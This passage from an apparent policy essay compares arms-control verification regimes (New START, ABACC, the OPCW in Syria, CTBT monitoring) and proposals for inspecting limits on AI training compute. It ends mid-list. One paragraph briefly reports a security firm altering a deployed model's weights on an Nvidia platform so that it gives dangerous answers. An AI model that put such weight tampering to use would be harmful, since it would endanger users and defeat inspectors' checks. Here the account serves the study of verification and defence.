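In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were seeking its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Ukrainian drones had struck one of Russia's main bomber bases two months earlier, and Putin accused the West of helping. His complaint resembled the security argument that Iraq and Iran had made, although Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads to protect it. The Arms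 Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* quotes a Russian statement that ruled out concessions until Washington dropped its "hostile policy", which suggests that Moscow was also using inspections as leverage.

Russia had its own complaint about compliance. The United States had met the limits partly by converting 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers so that they no longer counted. Russia did not accept the conversions and said the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit, according to the Russian state media account *The New START Treaty* (Sputnik, 2026).

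In response to the suspension, the United States stopped sharing data in March 2023 and notifications in June, and stopped admitting Russian inspectors. It kept giving advance notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement and of major exercises under a 1989 agreement, according to the U.S. State Department (2023).

Without inspections or data exchanges, the United States had to rely on intelligence, which worked fairly well. In its 2025 report to Congress, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far over New START's limits in 2024. It could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It judged that Russia was probably close to that limit and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The department said inspections and data exchanges would have been "uniquely valuable", though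 they would not have removed all doubt. It did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American national security.

Under parity, the only sanctions left are matching what the other side does and adding weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, estimates in *The Aftermath* how many warheads each country could add to its existing missiles and bombers.

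| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to about 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | realistically 400–500 | 200–300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

Weapons for bombers could be ready within days or weeks. Submarines would have to return to port in turn over many months, and loading all the land-based missiles would strain an American programme that is already late. The two arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation thinks a full build-up highly unlikely. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could pull ahead in a race to add warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Either side could use a build-up as a penalty, but it would then face the other's response.

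New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted it. His administration wanted a treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China refused, saying its forces were much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026) noted in October that, for the first time since the 1970s, Washington and Moscow had no strategic arms treaty, no informal understanding in its place and no talks about a new one.

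On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may leave slightly more room for negotiation. The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, Kommersant reported. A week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that the three governments had not yet scheduled consultations, according to the Russian news agency Bashinform (2026).

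If they do negotiate, an early deal is unlikely to include inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal in which states would use national or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and bombers, and cooperate to make the counting easier. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for all three countries, and warns that it could become unstable without formal verification. Michael Albertson's *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (2026) instead argues that a new American-Russian treaty should concentrate on inspections and sharing information, without numerical limits.

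### How much parity explains

The two countries agreed to no verification during the American nuclear monopoly and to a great deal after parity, but other conditions had changed as well. Nobody had satellites in 1946, so the United States could have checked Soviet promises only by sending people. Stalin kept the Soviet Union closed to nearly all foreigners, while Gorbachev, who accepted inspectors, was opening it for reasons that had little to do with missiles. The later treaties also demanded less, since they let both countries keep thousands of nuclear weapons, whereas Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to do without any.

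Military pressure also contributed to one of the successes. In 1983 the United States began deploying new intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet ones already in place, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The deployment gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain that it would otherwise have lacked. But the United States was matching a Soviet deployment, and it gave up the new missiles as its part of the deal.

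Equality alone does not easily explain verification after 1991. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia was poor, and American conventional forces were far stronger, yet Russia admitted hundreds of American inspectors. It still had enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, so the inspectors could learn little that would let the United States disarm it. America's large economic and conventional advantage did not harm verification while Russia could still retaliate. From 2022 Russia could still retaliate but refused inspections, so parity was not enough to keep inspectors in when the two governments were on opposite sides of a war.

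Some American critics think the attempt was always a mistake. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that Russia and China want to overturn the existing world order, so they have no interest in the stability that American negotiators seek. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. Britain and the United States, for example, could easily agree on limits but do not need any. Trachtenberg also points out that the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to attack American forces came after the ABM Treaty. Two Republican committee leaders made a similar case in January, writing that Russia had repeatedly violated New START and exploited its terms (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026).

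Gray's remark fits some of the history, since inspections flourished as the Cold War ended and stopped when Russia and the West were fighting a proxy war over Ukraine. It fits 1972 less well, because the United States and the Soviet Union reached strategic arms agreements that both could verify while they were arming opposite sides in the Vietnam War. The United States mined North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were unloading supplies, about two weeks before Nixon went to Moscow to sign the agreements.

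Trachtenberg's example of the Soviet build-up concerns the value of the ABM Treaty and does not show that verification failed. The treaty did not limit offensive missiles, and American satellites photographed the new silos as the Soviet Union dug them. The United States also discovered the Siberian radar and the banned cruise missile without inspectors or nuclear superiority.

The critics have a stronger case about what happened afterwards. The Soviet Union demolished the radar when it wanted a new treaty with the United States. Russia kept the cruise missile because it no longer valued the treaty that banned it, and the United States had nothing left to withhold that Russia valued more than the missile.

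## Verification by bodies that cannot compel

Each superpower could respond to the other's cheating by building more weapons, but most international inspectorates have no comparable response because they control neither an army nor a market. Their record is uneven, but it is better than we would expect if verification itself required superiority, as the broad reading of Choussat's claim implies.

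### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil built up their nuclear programmes under military governments in the 1970s, and each doubted that the other's was peaceful (Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge). Both refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. They also quarrelled over hydroelectric dams on the Paraná River until 1979. In 1980 their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement (Dunlap 2022, *ABACC to the future*), though neither country gave up the option of building a weapon.

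Engineers from Argentina and Brazil began to meet, and the contacts grew after civilian presidents returned to office, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. In 1987 Argentina's president showed his Brazilian counterpart the enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret at Pilcaniyeu, and Brazil returned the invitation the following year. The Asan Institute's *Transparency and Confidence Building in a Nuclear Weapons Free Zone* notes that these visits to the most sensitive sites came before any formal safeguards. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a joint working group met every 120 days, alternating between the countries, and its experts designed a system of mutual inspection. In 1990 Brazil's new president closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test.

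A participant in the final talks between Brazil and Argentina, quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, remembers five or six meetings that year. The negotiators wanted anyone handling nuclear material to have the same duties and rights in both countries. On 18 July 1991 the two governments signed an agreement creating the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The agreement took effect five months later, after both congresses had approved it, according to Marzo (2025).

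ABACC, the Argentine-Brazilian nuclear inspection agency, sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine plants and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. The inspectors are engineers on loan from their own countries' nuclear industries, so they know the kind of plant they are visiting. They collect seals and instruments from ABACC before each visit, and the plant's operator accompanies them. Each country's laboratories may analyse the other's samples. The two governments split the budget of about $5 million a year equally and appoint two members each to the governing commission. In 2020, by Dunlap's figures, ABACC carried out 114 inspections and spent 889 inspector-days on 77 facilities. That is about 11.5 days per facility, similar to the IAEA's worldwide average of ten per site in 2025. The IAEA inspects alongside ABACC under a four-way agreement in force since 1994.

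Inspections without the power to compel can work between equals because they can remove the motive to build a bomb. Suppose a country loses 10 units by building a bomb, and having one is worth 30 if its neighbour is building one too, but nothing otherwise. If the country puts the chance of a neighbour's bomb at 50%, it expects to gain 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 by building its own. If inspections lower its estimate to 10%, it expects to lose 7, so no heavy penalty is needed to deter it. The penalty in ABACC's founding agreement is light. If one country commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the agreement and inform the UN and the Organization of American States.

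The calculation applies only if fear of the neighbour was the motive. Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since the 1850s, and Dunlap describes them as "rivals rather than mortal enemies". The two countries also had an economic reason to agree, because West Germany, Brazil's main reactor supplier, announced in 1990 that it would make new nuclear exports only to customers that accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

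ABACC has never had to deal with a serious breach, and its ability to find a secret plant is uncertain because neither Brazil nor Argentina has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Dunlap doubts that the model would work where only one side has the bomb, as in Korea, but thinks it might work between India and Pakistan. One of ABACC's directors told him that trust began among the engineers and only later spread to the politicians.

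### Chemical stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers every country except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with about 100 inspectors. Members had to declare any chemical weapons they held and destroy them under the inspectors' supervision.

Russia declared the largest chemical weapons stockpile, 39,967 tonnes. That figure counts only the chemicals, not the shells and bombs that held them (SIPRI, *Celebrating a milestone*). OPCW (2017) announced on 27 September that Russia had destroyed all of it. The United States declared nearly 30,000 tonnes (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*) and finished destroying them in July 2023. By then, according to the OPCW, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide.

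The United States and Russia had both decided to destroy their chemical weapons before any inspector arrived. Congress ordered the destruction of the old American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had. Paying for the destruction was harder than agreeing to it. Russia relied on American and other Western aid at first and eventually spent more than $5 billion of its own, according to HeraldNet's *Russia reports destruction of all remaining chemical weapons*. Russia finished five years after the treaty's final deadline of 2012 and the United States eleven years after it, and nobody penalised either country.

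The inspectors could verify only what Russia had declared. On 4 March 2018, five months after the announcement, Russian agents in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. They used Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union had secretly developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Outsiders knew of it because a Soviet scientist, Vil Mirzayanov, had told the press in the 1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Banned Russian Toxin Used in UK Attack*. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after handling the perfume bottle the agents had carried the poison in.

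Russia denies that it ever had such a programme. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say which country made it, as the UK government's *OPCW Executive Council meeting* acknowledges. Britain relied on its own intelligence to accuse Russia, and a British public inquiry held Russia responsible in December 2025. The attack needed only a tiny quantity of poison, which inspectors who account for thousands of tonnes cannot expect to find. The attack is good evidence that Russia kept an undeclared capability, but it does not show that Russia kept a hidden stockpile large enough for war.

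Britain and its allies expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats, and in 2019 the treaty's members added Novichok agents to the list of chemicals that states must declare. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023. None of this seems to have changed Russian policy. In November 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accused Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny twice and of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine.

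### The inspection nobody has requested

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including sites the other member has not declared. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it, so permanent members of the Security Council have no veto.

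No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW's staff train for one every year but cannot start one themselves. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) observe that states do not use their right to request one when the violator has a great-power patron.

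Russian protection probably explains why no government requested a challenge inspection of Syria under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It explains less about Iran, which the United States repeatedly accused of breaking the convention in its first years without ever requesting an inspection. A government that requests one has to disclose some of what it knows and may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. That risk is considerable, because the host may keep the team outside the site for several days after it arrives in the country, which is long enough to move a small laboratory. The convention's strongest member has been as reluctant to request inspections as its weakest, so more strength would not obviously have led to their use.

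### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed about 1,400 people by the usual estimate. The United States prepared to strike Syria. According to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*, Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention to avert a strike, under pressure from both Russia and the United States. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away in 2014, during the civil war. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that other countries destroyed all these chemicals and that Syria destroyed the 27 production facilities it had declared. In no other case in this field has a military threat achieved so much so quickly.

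Assad kept some of his weapons, however. His forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. The United States bombed Syria after each attack, but Syria still did not correct its declaration. The OPCW's inspectors had been questioning that declaration since 2014. They compared it with samples, documents and interviews and listed 26 issues, seven of which they had settled by May 2026. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any member before, but this had no visible effect.

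*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested an inspection after Douma instead of bombing. OPCW inspectors had found nothing banned the year before at one of the targets, a research centre at Barzah near Damascus. An inspection might have shown whether the centre deserved to be a target, although Syria had months of practice at cleaning up before visits.

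Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW believes that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 its team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria then added a production facility and two storage sites to its declaration, and in July it regained its voting rights. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. In early November they identified equipment that is probably for making or using chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA.

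The OPCW was no stronger in 2026 than in 2014, but it had better access because Syria's government now wanted the truth known. Syria has handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and has 18 suspects in custody.

Military action has made the search harder. After Assad fell, Israel bombed chemical weapons sites to keep their contents away from extremists. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* that the strikes had complicated the work and that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The war in Iran also forced the OPCW to withdraw its team in March 2026 and suspend its work for several weeks. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before inspectors could examine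 them, and Syria is investigating.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but has never taken effect, because 44 named states must ratify it first and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway, with roughly nine in ten of its planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories working. Of the planned stations, 170 record ground vibrations, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound underwater, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, some of them also for radioactive gas.

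Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from the magnitude m of its seismic waves. For a test in hard rock, a common formula is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT. The designers wanted to detect one kiloton anywhere in the world, which gives a magnitude of 4.45. In much of the northern hemisphere the network can detect events of about magnitude 3.5, which corresponds to just over 50 tons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15,000 tons.

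North Korea tested its first device in October 2006, when the network was little more than half built. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the test at magnitude 4.1. The formula gives a yield of about 0.3 kilotons, well below what the network was designed to detect. The network also detected North Korea's other five tests. The last, in September 2017, had a magnitude of 6.1 and, by the same formula, a yield of about 160 kilotons. Estimates that allow for the depth of the tests are often higher.

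Seismic waves can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but they can't prove that the explosion was nuclear. That requires detecting radioactive gas, which may leak from the test tunnel. A station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test. The monitoring network found none after the 2009 test, but a station in Japan detected it 55 days after the February 2013 test.

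A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In 1966, an American experiment in a salt cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. With that reduction, a test of nearly four kilotons would look like one of 54 tons and might go undetected, although the state would have to dig an enormous chamber in secret and keep the gas from escaping. The network also cannot rule out very small tests. The United States has accused Russia of conducting some, and the seismic data cannot confirm or refute this. On-site inspections could help, but they require 30 votes on a 51-member council that will not exist until the treaty takes effect.

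Detecting nuclear tests hardly depends on anyone's strength. North Korea never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and sensors in other countries recorded its tests without its permission. But detection did not stop the testing, just as it had not stopped the plutonium programme. Apart from North Korea, no state has openly tested since India and Pakistan in 1998. Most of the states that could test had already decided to stop by the time the treaty's monitoring network was built, so the network's deterrent effect is hard to measure.

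### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that member or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, had a veto.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme as the Biological Weapons Convention was taking effect. Much of the programme operated under Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the real cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could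 not inspect the site.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five international security agreements, that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, reached the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Russia agreed to visits by American and British experts. The visits stopped within a few years, before any foreigner had entered the main military laboratories.

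Wasil and colleagues rightly conclude that the lack of verification undermined the Biological Weapons Convention, but inspections would have been difficult. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a state can produce a dangerous quantity from a small sample, so inspectors cannot account for stocks as they do with uranium. Even UNSCOM needed four years to get Iraq to admit its biological programme. A proposed inspection system for the treaty failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared for its companies' trade secrets. The strongest power therefore preferred less verification, and its military strength had done little to help it learn about Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme.

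### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s and was working on a seventh. IAEA inspectors visited some of its nuclear facilities throughout, but the enrichment plant that made the bomb material was outside safeguards, and South Africa had not joined the NPT. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and pressure from both led South Africa to abandon the site.

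President F. W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's bombs dismantled in 1990. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the government no longer saw a threat that required the bomb. It also wanted to end its isolation, and many people think it did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a future Black majority government. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, without mentioning that most of its highly enriched uranium had been inside weapons. De Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993.

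The inspectors had to establish that South Africa had kept nothing back, and they started with the enrichment plant's output. A plant leaves behind a great deal of depleted uranium, and the U-235 missing from it must have gone into the product. But a small error in measuring the waste greatly changes the estimate of the product. If a plant has left 500 tonnes of waste and the measured share of U-235 is off by 0.01 percentage points, the estimate is off by 50 kg of U-235, enough for two bombs. The first calculations did not balance. South Africa gave the inspectors the plant's operating records for its whole working life, which let them reconstruct what the plant had produced, and the remaining gap fell within the range of measurement error.

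South Africa let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency go wherever they asked, including places the military had used. They examined the bomb workshops and watched workers make the Kalahari test shafts unusable. In 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign that South Africa's nuclear inventory was incomplete, although it did not draw the "broader conclusion", its strongest assurance, until 2010.

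The International Atomic Energy Agency investigated nuclear programmes in both South Africa and Iraq. It had no force of its own in either country, and the Security Council backed it only in Iraq. South Africa had shredded some documents, including its bomb designs, but its account was believable because it gave inspectors its production records and access to its sites. Iraq offered neither when it said that it had destroyed its weapons.

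### What the parties wanted

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to study 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International organisations carry out 47% of inspections under multilateral treaties but only 5% under bilateral ones, where the two countries do the rest themselves. These organisations also use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Their explanation is that hundreds of states cannot all inspect one another, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

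These figures describe what treaties provide for, so a challenge inspection that nobody requests counts the same as a camera that runs every day. They also leave out negotiations that produced no treaty, such as the talks on the Baruch Plan. They show that verification by bodies with no force of their own is ordinary practice, but don't measure how well it works.

Weak inspectorates did their best work where governments had already decided against the weapon and wanted others to believe it, as with South Africa, the American and Russian chemical stockpiles, and Syria after Assad. Argentina and Brazil are the best evidence that inspectors can also succeed where governments are undecided. Neither had firmly given up the bomb when the visits began, and what each learned about the other made it easier to stop.

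When a government still wanted a weapon, weak verification bodies could sometimes detect the programme but could not make the government stop. Stronger powers did better in Syria in 2013, when the threat of air strikes led Assad to give up most of his chemical weapons. They did no better at stopping the Soviet biological weapons programme or North Korea's nuclear tests, and later American air strikes did not make Assad declare the rest of his stockpile.

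Great powers mattered more often as suppliers and funders. West Germany had reactors to sell, Western governments helped to pay for destroying Russia's nerve gas, and an American ship neutralised the most dangerous of Syria's chemicals at sea. An inspectorate that depends on such help can lose it for reasons unrelated to verification. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in October 2026 that the organisation was running out of money because they, and above all the United States, were paying their dues late. She warned that it might have to cut back its core work, including the missions to Syria.

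## How limits on AI development could be inspected

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so no inspector has yet had to verify such a limit for a rival country. Researchers have worked on how to do so since about 2020, drawing partly on nuclear safeguards, and engineers have begun to build the equipment. Choussat's claim was about AI, and these designs help show which parts of an inspection need a stronger inspector.

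### What there is to inspect

A company trains an AI model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of chips and repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does. It then runs copies of the finished model to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Inspectors could count the chips, visit the data centres that house them, measure their electricity use, check training records and interview staff.

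*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), a study led from Oxford, focuses on chips. Data and algorithms are also essential to AI development, but physical objects are easier to check. Chips resemble uranium in this respect, but inspectors can tell from a particle of uranium that it has been enriched to 60%, whereas a chip looks the same whether it has trained a forbidden model or recommended films.

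Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see a serious difference between inspecting missiles and inspecting AI models. Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, and experts on both sides could repeat the measurement. No equivalent instrument can show that an AI model is harmless.

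Most proposals therefore limit computing power, which is easier to count. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an agreement could set its threshold as a total number of operations or as a processing speed, and would also have to list the chips that inspectors track. The paper covers specialised AI chips and does not settle whether somebody could break a limit with ordinary consumer ones.

### How large a hidden site would matter

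A limit on total operations lets a cheat trade chips for time. If a training run needs W operations, and n chips each complete r useful operations a second, the run takes

t = W / (n × r)

Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ a second, roughly half the rated speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. A group of 1,000 chips performs 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reaches the limit in two million seconds, or about 23 days. The last column of the table shows what happens if better algorithms halve the operations needed for a model of the same ability every year for four years, a rate chosen only for illustration.

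| Chips at the hidden site | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for the same ability four years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 35 hours |
| 100 | 7½ months | 2 weeks |
| 16 | 4 years | 3 months |

Inspectors could at first ignore a hidden group of 16 chips, because a state seeking an advantage would be unlikely to wait four years for it. They would have to find a group of 1,000. With its cooling, such a group might draw one and a half megawatts, so its power use would not distinguish it from many factories. Four years later, 16 chips in two servers would matter too. Newer chips, which are several times faster than the H100, also make smaller groups matter, as better algorithms do. If an authority kept the limit at 10²⁴, it would allow increasingly capable models, but lowering the limit would give it many more sites to watch.

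A cheat could also divide the work among small groups of chips. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips have about as much computing power as one group of 1,000, and could train a single model together over the internet in about 23 days if they lost no speed. In practice they would lose some, but Harack and colleagues assume that the loss will become small and that algorithms may improve quickly, so their proposals have to cover small data centres.

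*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would first locate existing chips through declarations and visits, then track new ones from the factory.

Inspectors could use the formula for spot checks on nuclear containers to estimate how many chips to check. If a country had listed a million chips by serial number and location, then moved 1,000 of them to a hidden site, inspectors who looked for 2,300 listed chips chosen at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. But this cannot reveal chips the country never listed, including smuggled ones, so the method depends on records from the few companies that make the chips.

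### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that inspectors must check that a state's declared computing follows the rules and that it does no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence, so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. Three independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch seven in eight.

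One layer is security features inside the chips. Some chips can refuse to start with unapproved software and can issue a signed record of the program and model they have loaded. This gives the most detailed evidence of any layer, and in principle an inspector could read the records from abroad. But the inspector has to trust whoever designed the chip and holds its secret keys, and an operator that has the chip on site can attack it physically. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers, adds that current versions of the technology usually cannot handle training or inference for the largest models.

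The security firm Eclypsium showed that such trust can be misplaced by altering the weights of a model running on an Nvidia platform in under a minute. The model's user would not have noticed, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attack worked only with certain protections turned off, and Nvidia said it revealed nothing new to the industry. But an operator who wanted to deceive an inspector could turn those protections off.

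Network taps, the second layer, copy the data that passes between chips, and analysts compare it with the work the operator declared. Technicians would have to enter the data centre to install the taps, and both sides would have to examine the devices. Operators could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest ones would need redesigned equipment around the chip.

The third layer uses sensors that record physical signs of activity, mainly electricity use. It requires access to the power supply and, for part of the check, a small computing cluster that both sides trust. Inspectors use the power readings to estimate a site's total computing. They then rerun a sample of the declared work to test whether the declarations are true, and check whether all the declared work adds up to the estimated total.

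This is the computing version of material accounting, and it has the same weakness at large sites. A data centre with 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example can complete about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 99% of that, the remaining 1% is too little for a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations. At a data centre ten times larger, the remaining 1% would be enough for nearly four such runs.

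The other layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes must give employees a safe way to report violations and protect them from their own government. Interviews require a state to let inspectors question its engineers. Both could start soon because they need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each of 200 people in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%, compared with 18% for a project of 20 people. AI agents that take over engineers' work would weaken these layers by reducing the number of people who know.

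National intelligence, the sixth layer, is the only layer that does not need the inspected state's consent. Its methods include human sources, hacking and intercepted communications, and Baker and colleagues note that other countries would find it hard to check the results. They judge that the personnel layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. States could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on many unsolved problems.

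### Physical inspection and missing technology

Harack and colleagues asked which kinds of agreement states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They concluded that states could already check whether partners were using a jointly owned computing project as agreed. States could also share AI chips or knowledge about risks, if the giver accepted some danger of misuse. They could not yet check compliance with rules on what data centres compute, such as a limit on training.

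According to the study, this could change within a few years, given two investments. Data centres would need special-purpose verification hardware, and the parties would have to build a data centre that each had inspected, where they could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. The study describes much poorer prospects for detailed rules on AI in weapons, because few armed forces would open their drones or missiles to a rival.

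Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term because they rely on inspectors visiting sites. Most of the technology they describe needs years of research, but giving inspectors greater access can often substitute for it. A state that cannot yet make a chip report its location reliably could let inspectors count the chips and install cameras to show that none leaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes many people and cannot be continuous.

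Inspectors could also limit what a group of chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking, for example, 128 chips tightly to each other but only slowly to the outside. Inference would still work, because it needs to send little more than text, but training one large model across many groups requires constantly exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of updates is two terabytes. Sending it would take 23 days over a link of one megabyte a second, which could still carry text to thousands of users, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. Developers can compress the updates a great deal, so the limit would need a wide margin. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

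On-site inspection requires the least technology and the most openness. It involves the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, because it raises the chance of detecting violations but lets foreigners into buildings where a government may also do military work.

### Keeping weights and secrets inside

An inspector with access to a model's weights could copy them and leave with the model, whereas measuring a container of plutonium does not let an inspector take the plutonium. A trillion weights at two bytes each fit on one portable drive. The data centre that holds the weights may also be used to process intelligence reports or plan military operations, and an inspector from a rival state would want to see that work too.

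*Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that this problem reinforces itself. Each extra assurance may expose something valuable, while holding information back leaves doubts that opponents of an agreement will use to demand more assurance. AI worsens the problem by letting analysts infer more from the same data. The article cites the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

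Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, offers the most detailed answer to the objection about leaks. Cankaya assumes that the two sides are hostile governments with the best hackers in the world, and that neither trusts the other's chips. The check would run as follows:

1. Taps record the traffic going into and out of a group of chips. From each piece of traffic they compute a hash, a short string of digits from which nobody can work back to the original data.
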